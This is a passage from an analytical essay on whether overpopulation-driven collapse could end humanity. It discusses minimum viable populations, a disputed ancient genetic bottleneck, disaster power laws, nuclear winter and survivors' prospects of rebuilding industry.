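| Europeans after 1347 | About 80 million | 32–53 million | Recovered | Disputed |

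These cases are famous rather than representative, and none involved a whole species. Still, they give little support to the idea that overpopulation leads to extinction. The two human populations that disappeared completely were too small and too isolated to survive. The only populations that growth may have directly wiped out were animals that people had confined or left on an island.

Diamond compares the Earth to Easter Island, because humanity is as isolated in space as the islanders were in the Pacific. The comparison is right in that nobody could flee a worldwide disaster or come afterwards to start again, as the mutineers did on Pitcairn. The death of everyone on Earth would also end the species, which the loss of one island's people does not.

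The communities on Henderson and in Greenland depended on a few imports and had no other valley or coast to fall back on. Lack of an exit did not empty them, since some of the Norse did leave. The world imports nothing except sunlight. It contains every climate, crop and ore that people use, and its population is about a hundred times that of Europe before the plague. In these respects it is more like a continent, though far larger than any in the historical cases.

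Trade makes the comparison less reassuring. Ships brought both grain and plague to Europe, and modern transport can carry a disease around the world in a day. Many countries now depend on foreign fuel, fertiliser and machine parts, much as the Norse depended on foreign iron. If world trade stopped, they would all lose their suppliers at about the same time. A breakdown could also spread further than it did among Mangareva's neighbours, who had a single supplier, because a modern factory may need parts from dozens of countries.

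Such a breakdown would divide the world into separate regions, most with far more people than Henderson had. Nearly twenty countries each have more people than all of Europe had in 1347. If the world broke into 100 isolated regions, each with an independent 90% chance of dying out, the chance that all of them would die out would be about 1 in 38,000. A cause that struck every region at once, such as smoke blocking sunlight worldwide, could make that chance much higher. None of the past crashes had such a cause, so Europe's recovery after the plague is not evidence that humanity would recover from one.

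## Whether the survivors of a collapse would die out

If population growth caused a worldwide collapse, the survivors would be worse off than Europeans were after the plague. Land might be damaged everywhere, and the survivors might have no healthy trading partners. But humanity would go extinct only if every surviving group died out, either because it was too small to last or because hunger, violence, disease or a second disaster killed its members.

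### How few people could carry on

A minimum viable population is the smallest number of individuals with a good chance of lasting for a long time. Biologists' figures differ partly because they define "good" and "long" differently. Rodriguez uses a range of 100 to 1,000 people, provided there are enough of both sexes. In *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* (2008), the economist Robin Hanson assumes that 100 would be enough if they lived close together, because genetic studies suggest that groups of about seventy people settled Polynesia and the Americas. These estimates include only people who left descendants, so the actual groups were probably larger.

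The main biological danger is inbreeding. In a population with N breeding members, chance removes about 1/(2N) of the genetic variation each generation. A group of 50 loses about 10% in ten generations, and a group of 10 loses about 40%. Conservation biologists long used a rule of thumb that a species needs 50 breeding members to avoid serious inbreeding in the short term and 500 to keep adapting indefinitely. In 2014 Richard Frankham, Corey Bradshaw and Barry Brook proposed doubling these numbers to 100 and 1,000, the same range as Rodriguez's.

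A population can survive a brief fall below these numbers, because it soon stops losing genetic variation if it grows quickly. Rodriguez gives the example of Ashkenazi Jews, who descend from about 350 people living 600 to 800 years ago. They now number about 10 million, though they have higher rates of several inherited diseases. The *Bounty* mutineers and their Polynesian companions numbered fewer than thirty when they landed on Pitcairn, and most of the men died violently within ten years, but by 1856 the island had about 190 people.

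### An ancient bottleneck and its critics

Human ancestors may once have survived in very small numbers for much longer. Hu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Genomic inference of a severe human bottleneck*, compared the DNA of 3,154 living people. They counted how many genetic variants were rare and how many were common, then used a new program, FitCoal, to find the population history that best explained the pattern. In the best-fitting history, the population fell to about 1,280 breeding individuals around 930,000 years ago and stayed about that small for 117,000 years, or nearly 5,000 generations. The Natural History Museum's *Human ancestors may have almost died out after ancient population crash* explains that the 1,280 includes only those who passed on their genes, so the whole population would have been larger.

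Other geneticists doubt that the bottleneck happened. The 2023 study found it only in people of African descent, but everyone else's ancestors separated from their closest African relatives less than 100,000 years ago, so everyone else's DNA should show it too. Deng, Nielsen and Song (2024), in *A previously reported bottleneck in human ancestry 900 kya*, also constructed a hypothetical history in which a mild decline would leave almost the same pattern of variants as the bottleneck. Two other programs roughly recovered this history from DNA simulated under it, but FitCoal inferred a severe bottleneck. Cousins and Durvasula (2025), in *Insufficient Evidence for a Severe Bottleneck in Humans*, found that a history without the bottleneck fits the real data better.

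The original team replied in *Severe bottleneck of ancient Homo populations* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). They ran ten billion simulations and found FitCoal much more accurate than mushi, the program Deng and colleagues had used for their alternative history. FitCoal also detected a bottleneck in simulated data that contained one, while mushi missed it. But this doesn't show that FitCoal avoids reporting false bottlenecks, which is the test Deng and colleagues say it failed. According to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Ancient Bottleneck of Homo Populations Shown by High-precision Computation and Fossil Evidence* (2026), the team now finds no significant difference between African and non-African populations, which would remove the first objection.

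Even if a bottleneck did happen, it would be weak evidence about whether the survivors of a modern collapse would die out. Everyone alive descends from populations that lasted, so we can't tell from living people's DNA how many populations of the same size died out. Those ancestors were also skilled foragers in a place they knew.

### Bad luck in small groups

A small group can die out by chance even if its members usually have more births than deaths. Suppose that each person has children at a rate b and dies at a rate d, and let q be the chance that one person's line of descendants eventually ends. The first event is either a death, which ends the line, or a birth, after which two lines must both end. So

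q = d/(b + d) + [b/(b + d)]q².

When births exceed deaths, the solution that applies is q = d/b, and a group of n people dies out with probability

(d/b)ⁿ.

When deaths equal or exceed births, q is 1, and the group eventually dies out however large it is.

| People in the group | d/b = 0.999 | d/b = 0.99 | d/b = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 90% | 35% |
| 100 | 90% | 37% | 0.003% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 0.004% | Almost zero |
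| 10,000 | 0.005% | Almost zero | Almost zero |

With 40 births a year per 1,000 people, the three columns correspond to annual growth of 0.004%, 0.04% and 0.4%. The middle rate is close to Kremer's average for 10,000 BC to AD 1. Growing ten times as fast protects a group about as much as being ten times as large, so a hundred people on good land may be safer than a thousand on ruined land.

The formula assumes that people die independently of one another, but a drought or an epidemic can kill a whole village in one season, so large groups are less safe than they appear in the table. Living in many different places protects people against these shared disasters.

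### Scattered groups, stored food and falling pressure

Rodriguez looked at three catastrophes and estimated whether each would lead to extinction within about a generation.

| Killed at the start | Other damage | Survivors she expects after the hard years | Her judgement of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | Tens of millions or more | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | Ruined infrastructure, nuclear winter | Hundreds of thousands to hundreds of millions | Very unlikely |
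| 99.99% | The same, plus biological weapons | Tens of thousands | Fairly unlikely |

She thinks extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of initial survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000. She bases these judgements on a few hours' research into each question and calls them a first step.

Rodriguez's argument begins with a grace period, in which survivors live on what is left in shops and warehouses while they learn to feed themselves. One worry is that most people don't know how to do that. European explorers often starved in places where local people lived well. More than a hundred men of the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic because they didn't know how to hunt as the Inuit did. Rodriguez replies that between one and two billion people already live by small-scale farming, and that the others would have knives, lighters, fishing rods and books. She checked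 a popular survival guide and found nearly all the knowledge the explorers had lacked.

Food should also become less scarce as the population falls. Rodriguez cites estimates that the Earth could support about 10 million hunter-gatherers, or up to 3 billion people farming without modern industry. She expects survivors to fight over supplies until there is enough for those who remain, and then mostly stop. One commenter objected that people also fight for power and revenge, and another that two groups may fight because each fears the other will attack first. Both are right about motives, but small bands with hand weapons would struggle to kill everyone on other continents.

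The most important part of Rodriguez's case is that each group of survivors would live or die independently of the others. If 800,000 people lived in 800 independent groups of 1,000, each with a 99% chance of dying out, the chance that all of them would die out is 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000. If the same people lived in 80 groups of 10,000 with the same 99% risk, that chance would rise to 45%. She thinks 90% is the most anyone should assume for groups that large, which would lower the chance of all of them dying out to about 1 in 5,000.

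If there is a 5% chance that a single cause kills every group, the chance of extinction is at least 5%, however many groups there are. Rodriguez says her calculations understate the danger if the groups' fates are linked, and they would be closely linked if only one region had a survivable climate.

Small bands might also be too far apart to find marriage partners. Rodriguez calculates that if 800,000 survivors were spread evenly over the world's land in bands of ten, each band would have to cross an area about the size of Oxfordshire to meet another. Roads, rivers and abandoned cities would bring them together sooner. She worries more that fear of infection would keep them apart, but doubts that thousands of groups would all avoid one another for a generation.

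In Rodriguez's three cases, disaster strikes a world with full shops, whereas an overpopulation collapse would follow years of shortage. The world normally stores roughly 800 million tonnes of grain, enough to feed about 340 million people for ten years if it kept that long, but hungry people would probably eat most of it before the collapse was complete. A reader of her analysis adds that they might also hunt and gather the best wild foods to extinction. However, a slow collapse would give people years to learn to grow food, and damaged land could still feed some of them. Even if hungry people destroyed 99% of the wild food that could support 10 million hunter-gatherers, the rest could support 100,000.

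### Why breakdown could deepen a disaster

Hanson is more worried than Rodriguez about what happens after the initial disaster. A modern economy needs electricity, water, transport and many other systems at once, so a long failure of one can make the others fail. People also cooperate less when they stop expecting a future together. A judge who would normally refuse a bribe may take one to save his life, and others then expect theft to go unpunished and stop producing things worth stealing.

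He combines this with data on how large disasters tend to be. For many kinds, the chance of one with severity S greater than s follows a power law,

P(S > s) = ks^(−α),

where k and α are constants. A low α means that very large disasters are not much rarer than small ones. For deaths in war, α is about 0.41, so wars that kill ten times as many people happen about 39% as often. Most of the expected deaths therefore come from the largest wars.

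Hanson then extends the curve to disasters large enough to kill everyone, in two ways. In one version, people hardly differ in their ability to survive, so a disaster of severity S kills S people, or the whole population T if S is larger. This gives a chance of extinction of about 1 in 1,000 a year, or nearly 10% a century. In the other version, people differ a great deal, and the number of deaths D is given by

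1/D = 1/S + 1/T.

A disaster with S equal to T now kills only half the population, and cutting the number of survivors by each further factor of ten requires a disaster about ten times as severe. The yearly chance that a disaster leaves fewer than 100 survivors falls to 1 in 500,000, or about 1 in 5,000 a century.

The second version is more realistic, because people differ greatly in how remote they are, how much food they have and which diseases they can resist. But both figures are extrapolations, because Hanson's curves extend far beyond the deadliest war on record, the Second World War, which killed about 3% of humanity.

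His allowance for social breakdown is also speculative. In his example, only one in fifty survivors of an extreme disaster lives through the breakdown that follows. If civilisation collapses in Rodriguez's first case, she expects 4 billion survivors to shrink to between 10 and 100 million, a similar or greater proportional loss. A commenter on her analysis thinks this is far too pessimistic. He argues that losing half the population without other damage would leave twice as much stored food per person, and that the survivors could keep only the best half of the farms and power stations running. He adds that the Black Death did not reduce food production per survivor. But medieval villages grew most of their own food, so they had much less to lose from a breakdown in trade.

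### What could kill the remnant

For population growth to cause extinction through nuclear war, scarcity would have to help start a war between nuclear powers, the war would have to burn enough cities to darken the sky, and the resulting cold and hunger would have to kill people everywhere. The last step is the least plausible. In the models that Rodriguez cites, a war between the United States and Russia cools the Northern Hemisphere by 10 to 30°C but the Southern by only 5 to 10°C. Farming might still be possible in New Zealand, Australia and parts of South America and central Africa, and the cold would last ten years at most.

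Fallout would not reach everyone either. A 1983 study estimated that 10,000 megatons of nuclear explosions would make about 30% of the Northern Hemisphere's land lethal to adults. Today's American and Russian arsenals hold about a quarter of that, from which Rodriguez infers that they could make up to 7.5% of the land lethal. Abandoned nuclear power stations could also melt down, but Australia's only reactor is a research reactor.

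Future weapons could make it more likely that the survivors would die out. The commenter who thinks Rodriguez is too pessimistic believes most of the extinction risk comes from a war fought with millions of nuclear warheads, many engineered diseases and billions of drones that hunt down survivors. Hunger might help start such a war, but it would not explain why anyone had built those weapons.

An engineered disease with a long incubation period could spread around the world before anyone noticed it. It would have to do so before the collapse, because it could hardly reach isolated survivors once travel had stopped. If it infected 99.9% of people and killed 99.9% of those, about 16.6 million people would survive, half of them because the disease never reached them. Three such diseases would leave only about 66 people if they struck independently, but more would survive than that because the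 same remote islands and valleys would tend to escape all three.

The weakest step in this argument is the first, from scarcity to the release of a disease. People short of food rarely have advanced laboratories, and a government that released a disease to seize food or land would risk killing its own people. Someone might still release one out of fanaticism or by accident, but neither requires overpopulation. If a large population adds to this danger, it probably does so indirectly, by weakening governments and making wars more likely.

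Collapse would end most emissions, but the warming caused by past emissions would remain. Some further warming would come suddenly, because industrial haze now offsets perhaps half a degree and rain would wash most of it out within weeks. The jump would be larger if a sunlight-reflecting programme like the one Kemp imagines had also stopped.

Harvests could therefore fail just as survivors were learning to farm. The argument for extinction is weakest where it assumes that a hostile climate would leave nowhere habitable, since people could probably still live near the poles and in the mountains. Many survivors would fail to reach that land with suitable seeds, but some people already live there.

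Rodriguez's estimates leave out a second catastrophe and centuries of stagnation that end in extinction, which is the largest gap in her case. Kemp thinks no single hazard is likely to cause extinction directly, so he considers combinations of disasters especially important.

Natural disasters are a small part of this danger. In 2019 Andrew Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used the long survival of early humans to estimate that natural causes have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of ending humanity in any given year. Over a recovery lasting 20,000 years, that adds up to at most about 2%. But early humans lived across large areas, and survivors crowded into one part of Australia would be much more vulnerable to a single drought or epidemic.

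Weapons left over from before the collapse are a greater worry. A commenter on Rodriguez's analysis suggests that survivors might learn to use them again before restoring treaties, law or a stable balance of power. To cause extinction, a second disaster would have to come while the survivors were still few and reach all of them. The timing is the weakest part of this argument, because warheads deteriorate without maintenance and frozen viruses thaw soon after the power fails, while a growing population spreads into empty land.

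### Whether survivors could rebuild

Survivors would still have to rebuild civilisation to avoid an unrecoverable collapse. Hanson expects humanity to return to today's population and productivity within 20,000 years, even if only a hundred people survived. He assumes they would begin as hunter-gatherers and later multiply as fast as early farmers, whose numbers doubled about every thousand years. Hunter-gatherer numbers doubled only about every 250,000 years, so the recovery time depends mostly on whether survivors can keep farming or quickly regain it.

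The survivors would probably keep farming. Early farmers took thousands of years to turn wild grasses into wheat and maize, but survivors would inherit these crops. With so much empty land, they could also multiply much faster than early farmers did. At 1% a year, 830,000 people would become a billion in about 700 years.

Industry would be harder to rebuild than farming. People in several parts of the world invented farming independently, but the Industrial Revolution began only once, so nobody can tell how likely it would be to happen again. The first industrial society also had plenty of coal near the surface. Overpopulation could make it harder for survivors to industrialize again by depleting mines and soils before the collapse.

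Metals would be the smallest problem, because people have already mined and refined them. The world has about four tonnes of steel in use for each person. If 99% of people died, each survivor would have about 400 tonnes. Thin sheets would rust within decades, but girders and rails would last much longer, and copper and aluminium longer still.

Fuel is a harder problem. In Kemp's extinction scenario, survivors can't restore industry because people have used up the accessible fossil fuels, and the rest take too much energy to extract. A great deal of shallow coal still remains. In the Latrobe Valley in south-eastern Australia, for example, seams up to about a hundred metres thick lie close to the surface. If the world burned such deposits before a collapse, survivors would have to rely on wood, wind and water for longer.

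Wood could supply the survivors with a surprising amount of energy. The historian Tony Wrigley estimated that in 1850 England's coal provided as much heat as 48 million acres of woodland, which is one and a half times the country's area and about 1.2 hectares per person. The world has about 4 billion hectares of forest, so 83 million survivors would have nearly 50 hectares each. They could not use it all, because wood is bulky and much of this forest is remote. But they would not come close to the shortage that pushed England towards coal until their numbers had grown again.

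Hanson thinks depleted resources would probably matter little, because economic growth seems to depend more on techniques and cooperation than on natural resources. His evidence comes from countries that can import what they lack, which survivors couldn't do at first. He is less hopeful about knowledge, because a hundred people can't run a factory, so their machines would soon break and most of their books would be useless. He would stock a refuge with real hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers. Wiblin and Harris (2021) report in *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* that Rodriguez values preserved knowledge more than Hanson does and thinks 300 survivors might be enough to restore the population. Books would be much more useful to a million survivors than to a hundred, if people kept teaching their children to read.

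The philosopher William MacAskill similarly argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that humanity would probably recover even if 99% of people died, because the survivors would still have crops, tools and written knowledge. He worries most about the loss of easily accessible fossil fuels, which he gives as a reason to leave coal in the ground. Kemp objects that MacAskill considers whether climate change would make large-scale farming impossible, instead of whether it would bring down civilisation. This is a fair objection to using the book as evidence that collapse is unlikely, but it doesn't affect the argument that survivors could rebuild.

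Kemp's book *Goliath's Curse* (2025) is more pessimistic about modern collapse. He calls large hierarchical societies "Goliaths" and argues that inequality makes them fragile. According to NDIAS's *EHUM Talk* (2023), which announced his lecture at the University of Notre Dame, he believes that past collapses were usually good for most people, but that this is set to change. He expects a modern collapse to be worse and to last longer. Most subjects of ancient empires were farmers who could carry on after the empire fell, and those empires had no nuclear weapons. These are good reasons to expect more deaths and a slower recovery, but they don't show that humanity would never recover.

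### Why survival might not be enough

Permanent failure to rebuild counts as an existential catastrophe because people would remain foragers or poor farmers and never regain the medicine, science and wealth of earlier generations, or achieve anything better. The Earth has a billion or more habitable years left, but people unable to deflect a large asteroid would have little chance of lasting that long.

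Not everyone would consider this as catastrophic as extinction. People who object to Bostrom's definition might prefer a simple, fair society to a technological one. But many of the survivors' children would die young, as children did everywhere before modern medicine, and nobody would have chosen that way of life.

Bad luck alone could delay recovery for a long time but is unlikely to prevent it for ever. If survivors had only a 10% chance of restoring industry in each period of 10,000 years, the chance that they would still have failed after a million years would be 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. Permanent failure would require a lasting obstacle that kept the chance of recovery close to zero in every period. Worn-out soil can recover over thousands of years, but new coal takes millions of years to form. A world that had burned all its shallow coal would therefore come closest to facing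 such an obstacle, but only if industry could not begin again with wood, water and scrap.
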